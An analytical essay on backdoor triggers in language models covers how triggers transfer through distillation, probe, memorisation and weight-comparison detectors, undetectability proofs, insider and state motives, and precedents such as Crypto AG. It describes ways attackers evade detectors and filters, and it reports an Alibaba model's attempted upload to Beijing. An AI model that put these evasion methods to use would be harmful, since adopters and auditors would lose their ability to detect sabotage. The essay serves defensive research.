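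A student is most at risk of acquiring a trigger when it starts as a copy of the model the teacher was trained from and learns from the teacher's output probabilities. It can then acquire the trigger through unrelated data as well as through prompts that contain the trigger. A smaller model from the same developer usually has different starting weights, so belonging to the same family is not enough for transfer through unrelated data. Two versions of one model are an intermediate case. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B. The internal direction for a trait in one version helped predict the numbers that the other version wrote under the trait's influence, but less well than the other version's own direction did.

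A smaller model from the same family as the backdoored one can still pick up the trigger if it is trained to match the backdoored model's output probabilities, particularly if the training prompts contain all or part of the trigger. Most direct tests of trigger transfer paired models from the same family. Such pairs are convenient for both researchers and adopters because matching probabilities is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

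Distillation on a teacher's output probabilities can also pass a trigger to a model from another family. De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 into Mistral 7B, a model from a different company, using one of their common-word triggers. When the trigger was meant to make the model answer in French, the student did so 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. When it was meant to make the model help with harmful requests, the student complied about 21% of the time with or without it, so it had not learned the trigger, though it had lost some of its safeguards.

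A trigger that never appears in the prompts is least likely to pass to a student that comes from a different model family than its teacher and learns only from text. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and tried to pass the skill to Nvidia's Nemotron through unrelated answers. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for one whose teacher hadn't been trained to count letters. The smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning also came from different families and learned only from text, but DeepSeek chose the prompts. A developer that distils and releases its own students can put the trigger in as many prompts as it likes.

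Filtering a teacher model's answers does not make them safe to train on if the teacher was told to bias every one. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-3-12B to write short answers to ordinary questions while secretly favoring a chosen person, country or religion. They then removed every answer that contained a word from a list of related terms or that an AI judge connected with the target. When the target was Ronald Reagan, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the remaining answers still named him as its favorite in 74% of tests, and Qwen3-14B did so in 96%. Students trained on clean answers never did. The effect also persisted when another model paraphrased every answer.

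Draganov and colleagues also made a hidden preference depend on a password. But their teacher model expressed the preference throughout the dataset, while a backdoored model would behave normally on nearly all of an adopter's prompts. The strength of the effect also depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. The danger is therefore greater when a developer publishes a ready-made training dataset than when an adopter sends its own prompts to a backdoored model.

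## Would inspecting the weights expose a trigger?

Inspectors can often find a fixed trigger phrase in a small model, especially if they have a clean version for comparison. They have had much less success with broad triggers. The largest open-weight model in the experiments below has 14 billion parameters, a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. Inspection therefore makes planting a trigger risky for someone who alters and re-uploads a model. The original developer faces less risk, because it can keep every clean version to itself and choose a trigger with no fixed wording.

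An imperfect detector can still deter people. In the invented example of a state considering a plan, the plan stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached about 23%.

### Probes on a model's activations

In April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*, some of the same researchers built a detector for its backdoored models. They used a probe to read the models' activations, the numbers a model's neurons produce as it processes a prompt. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes how they made one from a single question. They gave the model "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

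$$u = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = u\cdot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ denotes the middle-layer activations at the last token of prompt $x$. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave, even though the question doesn't mention the trigger or the payload.

If you picked one prompt that set off the payload and one that didn't, the first had the higher score 99.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% on this measure, called AUROC. The same approach worked on the models with the year trigger, on those with the "DEPLOYMENT" tag, and across several base models. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

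But the researchers knew the trigger and put it in their test prompts. An adopter who doesn't know the trigger could still run a probe on every request and might catch the payload the first time the trigger appeared. False alarms would be a problem, however. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a probe flags 99% of those prompts and 1% of the rest. In a million prompts, it would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

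The test models may also have been unusually easy to detect. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of $u$, and although most did poorly, the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. The trigger had changed the activations so much that a randomly chosen direction could sometimes detect it. Anthropic warns that the method of planting the backdoor may have caused this, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the models may have been too simple.

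Later results are mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) mentions an experiment in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal, but the paper's own probes worked very well in another team's setting. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed word sequences switch the output from English to French or German. Patterns in the activations distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but here too the researchers knew the trigger.

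Some of the patterns that detected the trigger did not control the switch in language. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a probe can show that information is readable from a model's activations without showing that the model uses it.

### Recovering a trigger from what the model memorised

An inspector who doesn't know the trigger needs some way to find candidates, and searching without clues works badly. Khilar cites a competition in which automated search recovered about 16% of the triggers in a set of Pythia models, roughly as many as trying random sentences did.

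Microsoft's researchers found a shortcut, which the company announced in February 2026. A model tends to memorise the examples that someone used to plant its backdoor, so an inspector can sometimes get it to repeat them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Some of the outputs reproduce the planted examples, including the trigger.
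2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures how much the model's internal behavior changes.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes what the model writes.

The third step looks for three signs of a backdoor. The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens mostly don't attend to them. Second, the output becomes more predictable, because the trigger leads the model to produce the payload. Third, the words the model would otherwise have written become unlikely.

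The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Payload and model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile phrase, Gemma 3 (270 million) | 6 | 5 |
| Hostile phrase, distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Hostile phrase, Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Hostile phrase, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
| Hostile phrase, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
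| Hostile phrase, two models from a public site | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerable code, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. False alarms are less of a problem here than with a probe, though, because the scanner outputs a candidate trigger that anyone can try.

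It also needs only the model's files, which is a big advantage over two earlier detectors that the researchers tried on the 12 Llama models with the hostile phrase. Those detectors found about 77% and 42% of the backdoors, and the second had to know the payload in advance.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a similar effect with a trigger that cited an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Other RFC citations worked too, so a tester who tried any of them would have found the backdoor, but would probably have missed it without trying something similar.

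Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. They tested only fixed-string triggers taught by supervised fine-tuning. The last step also depends on a guess about the payload, although they describe the method as assuming no knowledge of it. They used one score that measures how similar the replies to different prompts are and another that counts security flaws in code. Neither would be much use against a model that slants its political answers, so an inspector would have to design a new score for that.

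### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

The method that Khilar published in November 2026 reads the weights without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the difference between the suspect and a trusted version acts on each token in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert, \qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

$\Delta W$ is the difference in one of the model's weight matrices, and $x_k$ is the input that matrix receives for token $k$. $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement on clean fine-tuned models. The token with the highest $z$ is the best guess at part of the trigger.

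The method fails without the second formula because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The inspector therefore needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, though these can come from unrelated tasks.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) was part of the trigger phrase. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. A simpler version, which detects only whether a model has a backdoor, caught every backdoored model. It also wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but flagged none of them after Khilar corrected for differences in how far training had moved the weights.

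These models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are small, and the study tested none with more than half a billion parameters. That matters because other methods of this kind have worked less well on larger models. Khilar cites a detector for backdoored adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. Keeping the trigger out of the earliest layers helped the attacker only a little, and the method still found it in 12 of 14 models. But when the attacker kept it out of all the layers the method examines and disguised the gap, the method failed on all 16 models. It also failed on all eight models that the attacker had trained to keep the trigger's score low. Those eight backdoors worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't change.

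The eight models are the most worrying for inspectors because hiding the trigger from the published method had no drawback for the attacker. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but other tokens had higher scores in other parts. A method that reported the top token from each part would have found the trigger, but nobody has measured how many false alarms it would produce.

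A trace in the weights is also distinct from the backdoor. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor had stopped working. An inspector who finds a suspicious word this way has to run the model to learn whether the word affects its behavior.

### When the original developer is the suspect

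Each of these methods needs something that an original developer can withhold or avoid.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Difficulty if the developer planted the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The weights and a prompt containing the trigger | The inspector doesn't know the trigger |
| Memorisation scanner | The model's files | The trigger may have no fixed wording |
| Weight comparison | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | The original may contain the trigger too |
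| Comparison with a matched clean model | The original model and the developer's training recipe | The developer may misstate the recipe |

*SilentCall* tested the last of these on its own backdoored agents. The researchers trained a benign model with the same recipe, leaving out the poisoned half of the data, and measured how far each model's weights had moved from the starting point. By their measure, the backdoored model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the benign model's at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times as far at 8 billion. They didn't test how closely an inspector would have to match the recipe. If the trigger was planted in pretraining, the inspector would also have to repeat the pretraining to produce the benign model, which almost no one could do.

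Another test from the same paper needs only the weights. At a high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, the backdoored agents issued the hidden command on 2% to 4% of requests that did not contain the trigger. The benign model never did so in 12,000 trials. This difference could help inspectors, but the researchers found the command by searching for its exact text. An inspector who didn't know the command would have to recognise it among the model's other high-temperature outputs. Reinforcement learning that penalised stray commands reduced the rate in the smaller model from about 3% to 2%, and a developer could try to reduce it further.

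A broad trigger, such as "the user works for this ministry", may have neither the recurring string that the scanner looks for nor the token that the weight comparison looks for. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of them. Khilar mentions an attempt to find triggers based on meaning, which succeeded on toy backdoors and failed on realistic ones. I expect a search for recurring strings to struggle with the Gaperon triggers too, because no sequence appeared twice in the training data.

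Haselhorst and colleagues propose the most promising method for broad triggers. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns how the suspect model normally works but not how it responds to the trigger. The inspector then looks for prompts on which the two models differ most.

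The test used 518 groups of ten prompts. The table gives results for four backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A ranking score of 1 means the most relevant groups came first in the inspector's top ten, and a random order would score about 0.02. The other columns show how far the gap between the two models exceeds the gap on ordinary prompts, in standard deviations.

| Trigger | Ranking score | Gap on the trigger | Gap on near misses |
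|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Severe emotional distress | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Federal job and a policy question | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The method did worst on the last trigger, the one most like what a hostile state might choose, but still did far better than chance. The researchers also trained models to keep their activations close to a clean model's and found that this couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

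However, they had added some groups of prompts by hand because those were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger about Harry Potter, but much less so for one about a single ministry's internal software. The method also reacts to unusual behavior of any kind. For example, it ranked politically sensitive topics highly in Alibaba's own Qwen2.5, so a high score isn't evidence that somebody planted a trigger.

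The eight models that the weight comparison missed show how easily a developer could prepare for published tools. The developer could therefore estimate its risk of being caught by those tools at well below 23%, though it would still worry about later ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tools might not expose every trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it.

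Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored, and $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. In other words, any test that an inspector could finish in a reasonable time would flag clean and backdoored models almost equally often.

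How well a trigger can be hidden depends greatly on what the inspector can see. The first construction in the paper, which works on any classifier, makes the model misbehave when its input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. An inspector who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find even one on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover an inspector who reads the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model, so it is more relevant to models that companies offer only through an online service.

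The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The developer runs the normal training procedure on honest data and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, an older technique that passes data through randomly chosen waves, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proofs assume that two problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are hard to solve.

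*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended these results to a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that an inspector with all the weights and unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The key holder can find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Khilar also cites a 2026 paper by Choudhary and colleagues that extends undetectability to pretrained image models, including vision transformers.

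The closest result for transformers, the architecture language models use, has a weaker guarantee. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls the guarantee "unelicitability", meaning that an inspector with the weights can't make the payload appear without the key. The inspector might still notice that part of the network looks strange.

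| Result | Models covered | What the inspector has | What the inspector cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers to queries | Find an input that shows the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Two simple model types | Weights and training data | Tell the model from a clean one |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Many deep feedforward networks | All the weights | Tell the model from a clean one, even with unlimited computing |
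| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image models | The weights | Tell the model from a clean one |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers | All the weights | Make the payload appear |

None of these results shows that a language model trained in the usual way can hide a trigger from everyone who examines its weights.

### Undetectable in theory and undetected in practice

A proof by Kaneko points the other way. It covers triggers that someone plants by training a model on examples, some with the trigger and some without. If the training works, the model has learned to tell the two apart. Anyone with a similar set of examples, including a defender, could therefore run the same training and learn the same rule. This means that a rule too hard to learn from examples is also too hard to plant with them.

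Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers hidden in sequences of 16 numbers. One trigger depended on whether the number in a secret position was large. The attacker's models distinguished triggered sequences from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. The other trigger depended on a secret calculation involving all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new ones.

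*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that no probe can do better than guessing on new inputs if the trigger follows a rule that looks random to anyone without the key. But by Kaneko's argument, nobody could plant such a trigger through labelled examples alone, so the theorem would not apply to triggers planted that way.

The proof offers an adopter limited reassurance because it assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and Kaneko says that having the weights doesn't provide them. In one experiment, searching the backdoored model produced good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but most runs failed at ten, and the search used the known payload as its target. The proof is more useful after an incident. Investigators who had collected enough triggered inputs could reconstruct the trigger rule and perhaps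 learn whom it was meant to target, which would make the sabotage harder to deny.

An original developer can also write weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover these methods, which the undetectable backdoors rely on. But those constructions are still far from a frontier model. The backdoored language models in this section came from ordinary training on examples, and many left traces in what they memorised, how their attention behaved or how their weights changed. I know of no competitive language model with a trigger that is provably hidden from an inspector who has the weights.

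However, a saboteur only needs a model that passes the tests people actually run, even without a proof that the trigger can't be found. So a clean result from today's scanners is weak evidence that a frontier model has no trigger, although the theorems give little reason to think that one would be impossible to find.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest avoiding the detection problem by having the developer prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure with genuinely random numbers. This would take considerably more computing than the training alone. They say this approach suits a customer who outsources only the computing, and that the problem is much harder when the developer supplies the expertise. A developer that chose its own data could include examples containing the trigger and still prove that it had followed the procedure.

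## Could a company or state keep a trigger secret and make use of it?

A company's leaders could probably keep a trigger secret for the year or two that a model stays in wide use, because few people would need to know about it. A few employees acting alone would find it harder, because they would have to get their altered model past their colleagues and into the public release. A state may have more trouble making a trigger useful than keeping it secret. It would risk the reputation of all the developer's models on a trigger that may never reach its target.

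Research on this subject picked up after *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warned that AI systems could have secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or audit it. A simple version is a model with a planted trigger that serves a government. The researchers worry more about an ambitious version, in which the model itself works out when and how to help.

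### Who would have to know

The number of people depends partly on when they act.

| Where someone acts | Who could do it | What might give them away |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People who assemble or filter the data | Stored copies of the data, filter logs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | One or two people who can add examples | Examples that show the trigger in plain text |
| Reinforcement learning | People who write the tasks and rewards | Reward code, saved outputs |
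| Swapping the finished weights | Anyone who can write to the storage | A file that differs from the one the company tested |

Fine-tuning is probably the easiest stage for a small group to plant a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check fine-tuning data less carefully than pretraining text, because they expect outsiders to poison the internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. An insider can also study the company's data filters and write examples that get through.

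But a colleague who happens to read the poisoned training examples may see the trigger and the payload together. Monitoring of Lamerton and Roger's training data detected the poisoned examples, which made up between 3% and 12.5% of the data.

A careful saboteur can disguise poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne note that in the Phantom Transfer experiment, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when it had an exact description of the attack. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that someone could split the poison between pretraining and fine-tuning so that neither dataset looks suspicious by itself, though this would usually involve people from two teams.

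In a large company, the group might need one person to write the examples, another to run the training and a third to make sure the safety tests don't expose the result. Everyone else could work on the model without knowing. Suppose each person who knows has a probability $r$ of revealing the secret in any year, whether out of conscience or carelessness. If $k$ people act independently, the probability that the secret lasts $t$ years is

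$$(1-r)^{kt}$$

If $r$ is 1%, an invented figure, five people would have a 78% chance of keeping the secret for five years, and fifty people would have an 8% chance.

The company's records could also expose the group. An employee might leak a dataset or training log years later, or a court might demand one. Such records could prove that someone planted a trigger, but an honest company would struggle to prove that no one had. Banerjee and Aarne note that training is not exactly repeatable, so an auditor who reruns it and gets a slightly different model learns little. Saving the model's full state at every step would help but probably take too much storage.

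### A company, a state or a few employees

Leaders who act by choice have the most control. According to Banerjee and Aarne, senior executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. One precedent they cite is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The company avoided detection for years, until outsiders measured the exhaust on the road. It then agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American claims.

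Volkswagen stood to gain from its deception because the cars were cheaper to make and nicer to drive. An AI company has a less obvious motive to plant a trigger on its own initiative. It might want to spy on a competitor, but most of the uses people worry about would benefit a government, and the company would lose its customers if anyone found out.

A state has the motive that a company lacks, and it can use legal threats and secrecy rules to keep people quiet. But its involvement means more people know about the trigger, such as the officials who approve the plan and the officers who choose the target. The state can limit how many people at the company know by approaching two engineers instead of the board, or by handing over a dataset without explaining its purpose. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) predicts that several states will have secret access to insiders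 at leading AI companies by the time AI can do AI research on its own.

Employees acting without the company's knowledge would also have to get it to adopt their altered model as its main model. *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025) argues that this is harder than making the model. The employees could overwrite the stored weights, but the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, would no longer match the original. Or they could persuade colleagues to choose their version, perhaps by including a real improvement. According to the article, persuasion would be easier, but either approach would carry a high risk of getting caught. A company can make both harder by combining several teams' methods in one final round of training, so that it never releases any single team's version.

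The employees also can't stop colleagues from training the model further. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that even waiting until the end of training may not help, because frontier companies keep updating their models. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because the company can't change the copies that people have downloaded.

A saboteur who gets an AI agent to do the technical work needs fewer human accomplices, but has to tell the agent what to do. The same article therefore recommends monitoring what employees write to AI systems. That might catch a rogue engineer, but not executives who control the logs. The monitors may also have backdoors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant one in a classifier that screens for harmful content.

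### What the law lets a state demand

People most often cite the legal powers in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Article 28 lets the authorities detain someone for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, or prosecute them if the obstruction is a crime. The law also requires agencies to respect people's rights and stay within their powers, and it gives people a right to report abuses. It doesn't mention sabotaging products.

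Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads these duties broadly. China's earlier counterespionage law mainly aimed to stop foreign spies, whereas this one obliges people to help China gather intelligence. Tanner objects that the law doesn't define intelligence work or distinguish obstruction from merely failing to help. It also provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

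Jeremy Daum, who writes for the website China Law Translate, argued for a narrower reading in 2024. Under Article 11, agencies should collect information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China. The penalties apply to obstruction, and Daum doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people take an active part in gathering intelligence. On this reading, an order to backdoor an exported model would go well beyond the text. But Daum also thinks a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist in practice.

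A May 2017 draft of the law named enterprises among those who had to help, while the final version refers only to organisations and citizens. Tanner sees this as a concession, though perhaps one with little practical effect. But Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, thinks lawmakers dropped the list so that the law would cover every kind of organisation. The law's reach abroad is also disputed. A Chinese law firm told Huawei in 2018 that its foreign subsidiaries and overseas employees fell outside the law's jurisdiction, but Carlsson finds nothing in the law that excludes a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries.

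This dispute may matter less than it seems. Carlsson argues that the balance of power makes it hard for Chinese companies to refuse the state, and that the law mostly confirmed what was already happening. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as codifying existing practice. A narrow reading of it therefore offers an adopter little protection. The law is evidence that Beijing could pressure a developer, but it doesn't show that Beijing has ordered one to plant a trigger.

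Other states have comparable powers. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets the government order a technology company to build a new capability for its agencies, and makes it a crime to reveal the order. The Act forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", but the definition excludes weaknesses introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. A trigger is present in every copy of a model but might fire for only one user, so lawyers could dispute whether the ban applies.

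Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers, with a judge's approval, order communications companies to maintain technical capabilities such as the means to remove encryption. In the United States, the FBI can demand certain customer records with a national security letter, which often comes with a gag order. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI unlocked the phone another way before higher courts could settle whether the government can force a company to write code.

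None of these laws was written with model training in mind. The countries differ most clearly in what happens when a company objects. Tanner notes that American companies have often gone to court over national security letters and their gag orders, while China's law contains no provision for such lawsuits. Secret orders also leak more easily where companies and journalists can resist. In January 2025, British ministers secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. The *Washington Post* reported the order within weeks, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain.

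### Two precedents from cryptography

A state can sometimes run a company secretly instead of compelling it. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) describes how the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 and went on to jointly run Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. They rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Over the decades, more than 120 governments bought the company's equipment.

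Crypto AG had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century — V*. Gizmodo reports that most of its former employees apparently never knew who controlled it, though some came to suspect. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, while the CIA stayed until 2018, according to The Daily Beast. The full story came out only with *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which drew on a classified CIA history.

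If ten people had known at any one time and each had a 1% chance of revealing the secret per year, it would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting 48 years. Either intelligence officers are much more discreet than that or the agencies were very lucky, though the secret did partly get out. Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the revelations weren't really news, because people had long known about the rigged machines. The operation continued despite the rumors, which is encouraging for anyone planning something similar.

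A rigged cipher machine is much easier to hide than a planted trigger. The customer's messages still arrive correctly, and the spies only have to intercept them. A model's payload has to change something in the target's files or systems, where someone may notice. A manufacturer can also sell secure machines to some customers and weak ones to others, but the developer of an open-weight model gives the same file to its targets, its own side and any security researcher who wants it.

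The second precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that generates the random numbers on which encryption keys depend. NIST, the US standards agency, included it in a standard in 2006. The algorithm uses two published points on a curve, $P$ and $Q$. In each round it takes a secret number $s$, outputs most of one coordinate of $sQ$, and uses $sP$ to make the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$ can calculate

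$$d\,(sQ) = s\,(dQ) = sP$$

That person can use an output to work out the next secret number, and so predict every later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007, but nobody could tell from the published points whether anyone knew $d$. The algorithm stayed in the standard, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in a widely used software library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the backdoor. NIST withdrew the algorithm the following year.

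The secret was a single number, so very few people had to know it, and the engineers who built the algorithm into products could do so in good faith. The algorithm remained in place for six years despite public suspicion from experts. The leak came from a contractor working for the state, which suggests that keeping a developer's staff quiet might not be enough.

Dual_EC_DRBG was short enough for experts to read in full and prove that a backdoor was possible. Nobody can do that with a large language model, which helps a saboteur. But without $d$, outsiders could neither use the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor nor show that it existed, whereas anyone who finds the trigger in an open-weight model can demonstrate it publicly or quietly use it. Even with Dual_EC_DRBG, intruders apparently tried to take over the eavesdropping capability. In 2015 researchers found that they had replaced $Q$ in firewalls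 made by Juniper Networks.

### Is it worth the risk?

Planting a trigger costs very little compared with training a model, so a state might be tempted to plant one just in case. But once the developer publishes the weights, an inspector could find the trigger even if the state never uses it. The state also can't switch the trigger off after a change of policy or aim it at someone else. If the state's own ministries and companies use the same model, their copies contain the trigger too.

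The trigger also has to reach its target. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence agents inside Western organisations slipping a password into files that a coding model will read. This could work, but a spy with that much access may be able to steal data or plant a flaw directly. The model is most useful when the spy can contribute a harmless-looking file but can't change the code that matters.

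Adopters move on to newer models, so an attacker also has to plant the trigger again in each new model that doesn't inherit it. *Secretly Loyal AIs* gives this as a reason for an attacker to wait until AI systems can plant loyalties in their own successors. Suppose each backdoored release has a 5% chance of exposing the scheme. After six releases, the chance of exposure is about 26%, which is above the 23% at which the state's plan in the earlier invented example stopped being worthwhile. Backdooring only one release keeps the risk at 5%, but then the target has to be using that release when the state wants to use the trigger.

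Exposure would probably damage trust in all of the developer's models, because adopters would have no reason to think it had tampered with only one. Carlsson warns that Chinese companies can already lose trust abroad when people know about the pressure on them, and a developer that few foreigners trust has less to lose from getting caught.

Even if investigators prove that someone planted the trigger, the state can still deny involvement, and the developer can plausibly blame a rogue employee or an outsider who poisoned its data. These denials might be enough to avoid sanctions, but they would be less effective at keeping customers, who can switch to another model without proof of intent.

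Careful adopters can also reduce the chance that the trigger does any damage. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends having models from different companies check one another's work, since a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised all of them. A second model could miss a subtle flaw, and the same government might control two models from the same country. Still, having an unrelated model review the adopter's code makes sabotage harder.

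The plan makes the most sense for a state preparing for a war or similar crisis, when one success could be extremely valuable and lost sales would hardly matter. But the state might have to wait years, during which others could inspect the model and find the trigger, or the target might replace the model.

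## Does odd behavior in released models show planted triggers?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a major developer hiding a trigger in its own official release. In the nearest known cases, Gaperon's developers announced their triggers, an outsider wrote the text that weakened DeepSeek R1's safeguards, and Mada altered models that other companies had already released.

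However, several observations are suspicious, and most involve Chinese models. The best known dates from October 2026, when a Canadian company detected an attempted upload to Beijing by an Alibaba model. Whether such behavior points to sabotage depends on how likely it would be if nobody had planned it.

### What would point to intent

Bayes' rule gives the odds that somebody planted a behavior, given some evidence $E$:

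$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E)}{P(\text{accident}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{planted})}{P(E\mid\text{accident})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of sabotage before considering the evidence. The second is how many times as likely the evidence is under sabotage as under an accident. If an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 99 and finds evidence three times as likely under sabotage, the odds rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. To reach 50%, she would need evidence about 100 times as likely under sabotage.

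A sharp condition for the odd behavior would count as evidence of this kind. Someone who plants a trigger has good reason to teach the model not to react to near misses, while a side effect of training tends to fade gradually as prompts become less like the ones that cause it. But a planted trigger can be blurry if the saboteur is careless. Lamerton and Roger produced a blurry one when they left out examples of normal behavior. Accidental behavior can also have a sharp condition. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models gave bizarre answers when asked to repeat certain strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, probably because these strings were in the models' vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in their training text.

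Those strings also gave strange results repeatedly, so repeatability doesn't prove intent. A failure to repeat is more useful evidence, because an input that rarely produces the behavior a second time probably doesn't contain a strong trigger.

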